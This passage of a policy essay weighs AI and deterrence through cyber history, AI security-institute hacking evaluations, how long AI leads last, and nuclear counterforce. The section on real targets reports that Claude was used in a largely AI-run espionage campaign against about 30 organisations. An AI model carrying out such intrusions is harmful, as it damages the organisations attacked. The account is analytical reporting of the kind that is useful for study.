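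This record is a problem for MAIM because the early steps on its escalation ladder are cyber operations. Such operations might delay an AI project, but the history gives little reason to think they would persuade a government to abandon one.

### The attacks that have not happened

Defenders of deterrence point out that nobody has used a cyberattack to black out an American city or kill large numbers of people. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and they caused another blackout in Kyiv a year later. American agencies reported in 2018 that Russian government hackers had also got into the networks of American energy companies, but the hackers did not cut off power there.

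A plausible explanation is that the United States could retaliate with sanctions or military force, while Ukraine could do much less to Russia. This fits the second calculation above, in which the likely response to a blackout outweighs its value. The contrast also adds to Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the American power grid by showing a state attacking one grid while sparing another. But Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and had more reason to attack there, so this doesn't prove that American threats made the difference. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye argues that people misunderstand cyber deterrence because they picture it as massive nuclear retaliation. He says that defences, norms, and economic ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker can also dissuade a state.

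The two sides partly agree. Fischerkeller and colleagues accept that deterrence may work against cyberattacks as harmful as an armed attack, but they say it fails below that level and that cyber operations alone do not deter. If they are right, the threat of air strikes, missile strikes and financial sanctions may have deterred the most destructive cyberattacks, in which case spending on cyber weapons contributed little.

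The best example of pressure from outside cyberspace is the American campaign against Chinese theft of commercial secrets. After years of complaints and a threat of sanctions, China agreed in 2015 not to steal such secrets by hacking. Healey and Snyder say that China drastically reduced these operations, and they call the drop one of the steepest on record. The drop did not last, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that defence and resilience are inadequate on their own, so governments should use legal action and sanctions more consistently.

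### What AI can do in hacking tests

Researchers can best measure AI's strategic effect in cyber, because they can build a network and see whether a model takes it over. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this since 2023. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos was clearly more capable than earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level exercises. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

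Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the best result on the same network had risen to 6 out of 10. The model also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI does not yet know whether this is a new, faster trend.

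OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Seven months earlier, it had first treated a model as "High", the level below. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined "Critical" models as those that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI makes these judgements itself to decide which safeguards a model needs. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

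There is also some evidence from real targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported public information as secret. Anthropic blocked the accounts and warned the victims. Using Claude reduced the human work needed for espionage, but nobody used the campaign to threaten anyone.

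### Whether AI helps the defender

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute says its results do not show how models would do against a well-defended company. Active defenders could make a large difference. Suppose the 32 steps are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model that completes 3 runs in 10 would then have about a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, and one that completes 6 in 10 would have about a 98.4 per cent chance. If defenders could lower that chance to 90 per cent, only about 3 per cent of full runs would succeed.

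But an AI agent can try again with little effort. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, would give it about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once, unless the defenders noticed and shut it out. Denial therefore also works differently in cyberspace. An attacker loses ships and soldiers in a failed landing but may lose almost nothing in a failed intrusion. If rC is close to zero, attacking is worthwhile at any p above zero, so better defences can protect a network without deterring attacks on it.

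Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI tried this on its research platform. Companies that restrict their best models to trusted users can give those users a head start, but it is getting shorter. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, one that anybody can download and modify, was 4 to 7 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A head start of this length could greatly benefit a bank that repairs its systems within days, but it would do almost nothing for a water company that takes a year to install updates. In the near term, AI may therefore help attackers against the slowest defenders while helping the best defenders against all attackers.

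### Adoption without an explicit threat

Armed forces are adopting these tools quickly. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force in the spring of 2026 to put leading models on their most secret systems. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the Army's cyber commander saying AI agents help to run, defend and attack networks, with people checking all their work. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that NATO operators built and used AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help.

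None of this specifies what a rival must not do or what will happen if it does. The closest thing to a threat is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which puts adversaries "on notice" about the quality of American cyber operators and tools and says the United States will not confine its responses to cyberspace. The strategy discusses AI mainly in its passages on defence, where it claims deterrence by denial, saying that AI-powered security will help "deter intrusions at scale". It also calls for AI agents to disrupt attackers' networks, but it does not threaten a named rival with an AI-run attack, and no other government seems to have done so publicly either.

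Some commanders are more worried about being attacked. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* reports that Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who leads the Air Force's cyber forces, warned in August that AI gives non-state groups access to advanced hacking. His four priorities are all about protecting American networks. Healey and Snyder think AI makes a cyber version of mutual assured destruction slightly more plausible because it is increasing both vulnerability and the power of attacks, but they say cyberattacks have so far never been destructive enough for that.

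### If AI becomes much more than a hacking tool

AI already differs from the cyber precedent because a state could demonstrate the threat more easily than it could with an ordinary hacking tool. A flaw loses its value once the software maker repairs it, but the model that found it can look for others. The state could therefore reveal some flaws to prove its ability without giving up the means of finding more. Repeated demonstrations would still help the rival secure its systems, and eventually there might be few serious flaws left to find.

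The comparison with cyber capabilities weakens as AI spreads into other military work. If AI guided thousands of drones against an invasion fleet, the victim would know who had attacked it, and the harm would far exceed the level that justifies retaliation. Hackers cannot hold territory or replace lost ships, but AI might help a state do both by improving its weapons and factories. The second offset and electrification are better precedents for those uses. Access would also be less equal, since a criminal group can download a model but cannot build the military forces needed to use it in these ways.

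Fischerkeller and colleagues point out that no state has used cyber capabilities in a military crisis between nuclear-armed equals. Two decades of peacetime cyber theft and spying are therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it thought a rival's AI might disable its command systems in the first hours of a war.

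## Whether an AI lead could be decisive

A government has reason to fear that kind of attack only if a rival can get well ahead in AI and stay ahead long enough to turn better models into weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks one to three years would be enough. Sceptics reply that AI leads have lasted only months, too little time for armed forces to build much with them. They also argue that a country that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities is dangerous to attack, even if it is far behind in everything else.

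### How long earlier leads lasted

The dates below are first tests for the two bombs and entry into service for the other weapons.

| Technology | First holder | Next holder | Gap | Main reason for its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | Industrial base: Germany already had the shipyards and gun makers |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Espionage, together with a crash building programme |
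| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years | Shared science: Soviet physicists reached their designs largely by themselves |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years | Industrial base: Soviet guidance and electronics were weaker |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, October 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years | Industrial base: engines, materials and design experience |

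The hydrogen bomb has two dates because people disagree about what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The American device of 1952 had a two-stage design with almost no upper limit on its power, but it weighed more than 70 tonnes and no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet bomb of August 1953, as Holloway explains in *Stalin and the Bomb*, was small enough for a bomber but got much less of its power from fusion. Soviet scientists first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. The Soviet Union was therefore nine months behind if the 1953 bomb counts, three years behind if only two-stage designs count, and arguably ahead if the bomb had to fit in an aircraft. Estimates of AI leads also depend on which measure is used.

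Secrecy explains little of the long American lead in stealth. Some of the mathematics behind the first stealth aircraft came from a 1962 paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which a Lockheed engineer read in translation. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare Germany's quick response to the Dreadnought with China's long struggle to match the American F-22 fighter. They argue that weapons are now so complex that an imitator needs years of design and manufacturing experience, which spies cannot steal.

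A long lead can also leave its owner worse off. American officials kept limits on multiple-warhead missiles out of the 1972 arms agreement with Moscow, partly to preserve their lead. But Soviet missiles were bigger, and once Soviet engineers caught up, the largest could carry up to ten warheads each. By the late 1970s, American planners feared an attack on their own missile silos. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreement, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where the technology would lead.

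### AI lags in 2026

By most measures, recent AI leads have been shorter than any of these. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. On cyber tasks it was six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, but these figures only approximate China's lag because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

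The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares countries more directly. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, to be about eight months behind leading American models. It based this estimate on nine tests in five fields, from mathematics to software engineering. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might grow to nine months, but that is a guess about the effect of new restrictions.

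| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks, June 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4, five fields, 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
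| Chinese models under tighter restrictions | Tom's Hardware | Perhaps 9 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that CAISI used a private test of its own and an unusual scoring method for another, which may have made the gap look wider. It also objects that both CAISI and Epoch run models in simple, standard set-ups, without the coding tools that companies train them to use. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, however, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months would give CAISI's eight, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

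Press reports on the American lead in AI vary much more widely than measurements of it. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the lead. The British and American institutes tested the model that month, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

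Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a more favourable figure for China from Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, compared with 83.4 for the leading Anthropic model. But a 3 per cent gap on one set of tests does not show how many months of work separate the two companies, or how their models would compare on military tasks.

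All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. A company may have a better model in its laboratory, and a secret government project could have a longer lead that outsiders couldn't measure. For released models, the lag has stayed under a year on every estimate.

One reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. Distillation can help a rival catch up, as espionage helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb. It takes much less effort, because a developer may only need accounts with an AI company, whereas the spy Klaus Fuchs had to get into Los Alamos.

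### Export controls as an attempt to lengthen the lead

A lead in chips should last longer than a lead in models, because making chips takes the kind of accumulated experience that Gilli and Gilli describe. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If Chinese companies can copy a model within months but cannot get enough chips to train or run the next one, they should fall further behind with each generation.

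The policy has both loosened and tightened. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies had also been using a gap in the rules to rent computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, but by November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened the conditions for such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

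DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT should perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. On that measure, China would need 25 Huawei chips to match one R200, plus the power to run them and the wiring to connect them. The difference in memory is much smaller, at 144 gigabytes against 288, so the disadvantage will depend on the task.

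It's too early to say how much the controls have added to the American lead. Estimates of China's lag were larger in the autumn than a year before, but the later estimates mostly cover cyber tasks, while the earlier ones cover general ability. Anthropic also strengthened its defences against distillation in October, so any slowdown in China could have more than one cause. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese researchers are getting good enough at adapting models to domestic hardware to weaken the controls' effect. The evidence so far suggests a gain of months, and a lead of several years would require the controls to work much better than they have.

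### Four months against one year and three

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, recounts asking people in Washington who wanted tighter controls how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Amodei wants the lead so that American companies can slow down without falling behind, and for that purpose a four-month lead allows up to four months of delay. Whether a lead gives a military advantage depends on how it compares with the time it takes to turn a model into something that armed forces can use.

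If the AI lead is longer than the time needed to field a new weapon, the leader has the weapon before the rival has a comparable model. If the lead is shorter, the rival has a comparable model before the weapon is ready, and can use the remaining fielding time to design a copy or a countermeasure.

| Fielding time | With a lead of 4 months | With a lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Weapon ready 3 months before the rival has the model | Weapon ready 8 months before |
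| 1 year | Rival has the model for 8 months before the weapon is ready | Rival has it for 3 months |
| 3 years | Rival has the model for 32 months before the weapon is ready | Rival has it for 27 months |

A lead shorter than T still has some value. If both countries take three years to build the weapon, a country with a four-month lead gets it four months earlier. But the lead in finished weapons is L plus the rival's fielding time minus the leader's, so a rival that builds slightly faster can cancel it. If the leader takes one year to field the weapon, a rival starting four months late has to field it in eight months to draw level. If the leader takes three years, the rival has 32 months, only 11 per cent less time than the leader. In longer programmes, the speed of factories and procurement offices therefore matters more than who had the better model at the start.

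Three years would be fast for a major weapon. The F-117 took almost five years from the decision to build it to the first combat-ready squadron, although it was an urgent secret project with strong backing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that better designs would not remove such delays. If AI produced a brilliant plan for a drone swarm, a country would still have to build the factories, and its armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about training and use. People and departments with conflicting interests would argue over many of those decisions.

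Software is different because some cyber operations need hardly any fielding time. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A four-month lead could be valuable for work like this. But GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the best models on cyber tasks, so a country can do harm without being in the lead.

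### What a disarming attack would need

A lead would be decisive in the fullest sense if it let one state attack another without fear of nuclear retaliation. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more to the race than AI itself. In its view, the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and countries will take great risks to restore deterrence if it fails, whoever wins.

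Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in an interview with Rodriguez, describe three ways to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate. A state could destroy the rival's weapons in a counterforce attack, disable the command networks that would order their use, or build defences strong enough to stop whatever was left. A combination might work better than any one alone, since a defence that could not stop 500 missiles might stop five.

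Silos have known locations, so counterforce depends heavily on finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. Submarines are safe mainly because seawater blocks radar and most light. A hit would easily destroy a mobile launcher, but launchers are hard to hit because they keep moving. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If faster sensors and analysis cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 35 square kilometres, and far fewer weapons could cover it. AI could shorten the delay by identifying launchers in satellite images as soon as the images arrive, whereas human analysts might need hours.

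### The case that a lead could disarm a rival

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that computers had already made nuclear forces much more vulnerable before the recent advances in AI. States protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them, but hardening is less effective against more accurate weapons, and better sensors have made hiding more difficult. By their estimate, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. They conclude that deterrence is not permanent and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

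Govind Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, extends the argument to AI. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a disarming attack has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. The attacker would have to:

- stop the victim from launching when it detects the attack
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
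- destroy all the silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites can detect the surface wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and satellites with lasers might see to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather. Once satellites found the submarines, underwater drones would follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles that survived the attack. More accurate warheads could also be less powerful, which might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

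His cost figures don't quite support the conclusion. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker would spend more on defence than its rival spends on missiles. He reverses this result by supposing that interceptors fall to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. But the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only bring them to $1 million, and the two sides would break even.

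Even a tenfold fall in cost may be optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the work is intellectual. Research and administration made up about half of one company's costs and over two-thirds of the other's. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the interceptor would still cost between $3 million and $5 million. The remaining costs are for materials, components, technicians and engineers. Pimpale notes that components could become cheaper too, since an instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances raise costs. These savings might cut costs tenfold, but they would have to reach almost every supplier.

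The case also requires the rival to stay behind until the mid-2030s. Satellite networks and interceptors take years to build, and the rival would have time to use its own AI to make missiles and decoys cheaper. Pimpale's argument is a useful warning about a lead of many years, but if lags stay as they were in 2026, a rival would have a comparable model long before the first interceptor was in orbit.

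### Complexity, testing and cheap countermeasures

Fearon thinks that even superintelligence would not end mutual vulnerability. A disarming attack needs thousands of sensors, weapons and people to work together on the first attempt. If an attacker has 300 targets and an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 per cent. Real failures would not be independent, since one faulty assumption about how submarines behave could save every submarine, and the attacker would have no way to find that fault in advance.

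Nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target, so its planners would have to rely on simulations built on guesses. Fearon doubts that AI could then give a reliable probability of success, and the attacker would need to be very confident. In the calculation pV − rC, suppose the attacker is sure to win a prize worth 10 if nothing survives, and that losing several cities would cost 1,000. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 per cent. A leader who couldn't tell whether that chance was 1 per cent or 20 would be taking a huge gamble.

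The defender can also make an attack harder at much lower cost. It can disconnect its command computers from outside networks and use printed code tables. A commander can choose a patrol route by tossing a coin in private, so that no amount of intelligence can predict it. If AI made the oceans transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, beyond the reach of hostile ships. If missile defences became nearly perfect, states could deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them in. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences.

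Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) adds that AI can help the side that is hiding. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that combine false signals, radar deception and AI-generated fakes. More data would not solve the attacker's problem, because the defender would be producing some of it. Geist also argues that some problems of combining sensor readings are too complex for any computer to solve, though this general limit doesn't show that a particular submarine is safe.

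If 100 real launchers were hidden among 900 decoys, an attacker whose AI system identified 95 per cent of each correctly would find 95 launchers, waste weapons on 45 decoys and leave five launchers to retaliate. If better decoys cut the system's accuracy to 80 per cent, 20 launchers would escape and the attacker would target 180 decoys. The Modern War Institute article describes a similar contest at sea, where underwater drones imitate the movements and signatures of missile submarines. According to the article, advantages in this contest would probably be short-lived and hard for either side to judge. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, notes that an attacker that found every submarine would still have to destroy them all at the same moment.

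If Fearon is right, economic and conventional military superiority would give the leading state little power over a nuclear-armed state's vital interests. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its strength.

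He accepts that an AI lead could bring smaller gains, such as helping a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan, and in that case how quickly each side adopts AI could matter a great deal. A lead could therefore decide a regional war even if it did not allow a state to disarm its rival.

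Fearon's argument seems stronger about what an attacker could rely on than about how safely a defender would respond. Disconnecting a computer is quick, but designing and building a new missile submarine can take more than a decade. A state that discovered its weakness late might choose faster and more dangerous remedies, such as hiding bombs in foreign cities or letting machines order a launch. North Korea said in 2022 that its forces would strike automatically if an attack endangered their command system. Horowitz (2026) finds that states more confident in their second-strike forces will probably be less inclined to use AI in such ways. So even a lead too small to disarm a rival could frighten it into steps that make nuclear war more likely.

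### If AI starts to improve itself

These arguments assume that technology will keep advancing at roughly its past speed. Aschenbrenner replies that AI able to do its own research would speed up progress. If research ran ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would face an opponent ahead by 40 months of progress at the old pace. Countermeasures that normally arrive in time might then arrive too late.

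This could make a lead decisive only if the fielding of new weapons sped up along with research. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, accepts that a very fast takeoff could open a window in which rivals are vulnerable. But armed forces would still need time to test new weapons and change their doctrine, and faster research wouldn't let the leader rehearse an attack on its rival's real submarines. The reply is therefore much more convincing for cyberattacks on command networks than for satellites, interceptors and underwater drones.

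AI companies already use their models for research, but Epoch's index of capability has so far risen steadily. Several developments would suggest that the old pattern was breaking:

- The lag of the best followers grows from months to years, even though they still have plenty of chips.
- The leader's models start to improve much faster on tests that its rivals' models do not.
- Companies take an AI-designed missile or satellite from first drawing to service in months, at a tenth of the usual cost.
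- A navy uses new sensors to find its own missile submarines again and again while their crews try to hide.

If a navy tried to find its own submarines and succeeded, that result would weaken Fearon's and Geist's case the most, because it would realistically test at least one part of a disarming attack. It would not show that a rival's submarines were equally easy to find, since they sound different and patrol other waters. The navy would also have strong reason to keep the result secret.

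## Whether a rival can see the capability

Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, because every quantity in Snyder's calculation, pV − rC, is the rival's own estimate. A navy that secretly learned to find missile submarines would have a better weapon but no better deterrent. A weapon that the rival wrongly believes exists can still deter it. Suppose again that pV is 8 and r is 0.2. If the rival would lose 50 to retaliation but expects to lose only 5, attacking looks worth 8 − 1 = 7, and it attacks. If it would lose only 5 but expects to lose 50 because it believes in a weapon that does not exist, attacking looks worth 8 − 10 = −2, and it does not attack.

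Holmes (2020) recalls in *Article Review 145* that Henry Kissinger defined deterrence as the product of capability, will and belief. If belief is zero, deterrence is zero, however great the capability and will.

### When states conceal a weapon and when they show it

Like cyber tools, some other weapons lose value once a state has shown them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare the problem to the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but tells nobody. A state that keeps a capability secret deters no one, but rivals may not believe a claim without proof, and a demonstration may help them defend themselves.

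Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that the choice to conceal or reveal a capability depends on whether its owner has other ways to do the same job and whether the rival could easily respond.

| | Rival could respond quickly | Rival would need years |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| Owner has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal |

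An American electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING seems to belong in the top left. According to East German intelligence sources, it could interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces, and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. The radio intercepts that the United States released in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, fit in the bottom right. They showed that Moscow was lying about the attack. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

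The United States first hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, then chose to reveal it. In the 1960s the US Navy kept its methods secret because it thought the Soviets could soon counter them. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American sailor, gave the secret away. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of that ability and discussed it openly in Congress, because they believed Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines. In International Security's *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), Austin Long quotes a former official who wanted to show Moscow a mountain "too high to climb". Long thinks this was fairly effective, but an American official's account is evidence only of what Washington intended.

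Long is more doubtful about revealing secrets in a crisis. The rival may back down, fix the weaknesses it has just learned about and return two years later. He sees more value in peacetime demonstrations, which can influence what the rival builds.

A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective but fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Holmes agrees that a state can do this, but adds that crews may use a weapon badly if extreme secrecy keeps them from practising with it in realistic conditions.

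### Filter papers and the Soviet test of 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. After it landed, technicians found traces of the dust on the filters. Burr (2009) describes this as the 112th alert from a detection system that had begun routine operation only that spring. The previous 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes. After more flights and laboratory tests, scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

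Even so, not everyone was convinced. The CIA's director had told President Truman on 9 September that an explosion in Asia was the first hypothesis, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Yet on 20 September CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. That day, after a panel of leading scientists had unanimously accepted the evidence, Truman told David Lilienthal that he was not certain the Russians had the bomb. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* suggests that this doubt may explain why his announcement three days later mentioned an atomic explosion but not a weapon.

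CIA officers in the field had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making a form of calcium used to produce uranium metal. The analysts who wrote the forecasts did not take this into account, so the failure was not entirely due to a lack of information. After the test, the Americans overestimated Soviet capability. In October the Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States, but even by the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs. The Americans learned from detecting one explosion that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but they learned almost nothing about how many it had.

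Stalin did not want the Americans to find out about the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, because he feared they would speed up their own programme, which they did. For a state that is behind, secrecy can be more useful than the deterrent effect of a few weapons.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Nikita Khrushchev then boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had few ways to check his claim. Their U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960, ending the flights. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his campaign for president that year.

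| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers, with the Air Force arguing for more |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Photographs from the Corona satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, were the main reason for the drop between June and September. The true number was probably about four. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said publicly that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

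Khrushchev's bluff gained him little. He demanded in 1958 that Western troops leave West Berlin, and they stayed. Fear of the missile gap also helped to justify the American build-up of Minuteman and Polaris missiles, which left the Soviet Union much further behind. Some historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the bluff had collapsed. Exaggerating a capability can therefore provoke a competition that the bluffer cannot easily afford.

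Satellites solved this problem because a missile launcher was large, stayed in one place and had only one use. Analysts who found one in a photograph knew roughly what it could do.

### Nerve agents and biological weapons

Germany refrained from using nerve agents in the Second World War partly because it wrongly believed the Allies probably knew about them too. Overy treats this restraint as a rare success of deterrence before 1945. German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, and a secret factory made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the war. The Allies had nothing like it. Jonathan Tucker recounts in *War of Nerves* (2006) that when Hitler asked the chemist Otto Ambros in 1943 what the other side had, Ambros said the Allies probably knew about tabun. German scientists had noticed that American journals no longer published work on related chemicals and inferred a secret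 weapons programme, but the Americans were protecting research on insecticides.

Ambros himself gave this account of the meeting while on trial after the war, when he had reason to make himself look like a restraining influence. Germany also had other grounds for caution. Britain and the United States had threatened to retaliate with gas, they had large stocks of mustard gas, and by 1944 their bombers could reach any German city. The imaginary nerve agents added to a real threat, and nobody can say how much difference they made.

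The Soviet biological weapons programme is the opposite case, in which the weapons were real but the rival did not know about them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon after set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe its growth in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. American officials became suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. They learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected in 1989.

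Moscow could not threaten anybody with these weapons without admitting that it had breached the treaty, so its spending on them did not deter rivals. Moscow may have wanted them only for fighting a war.

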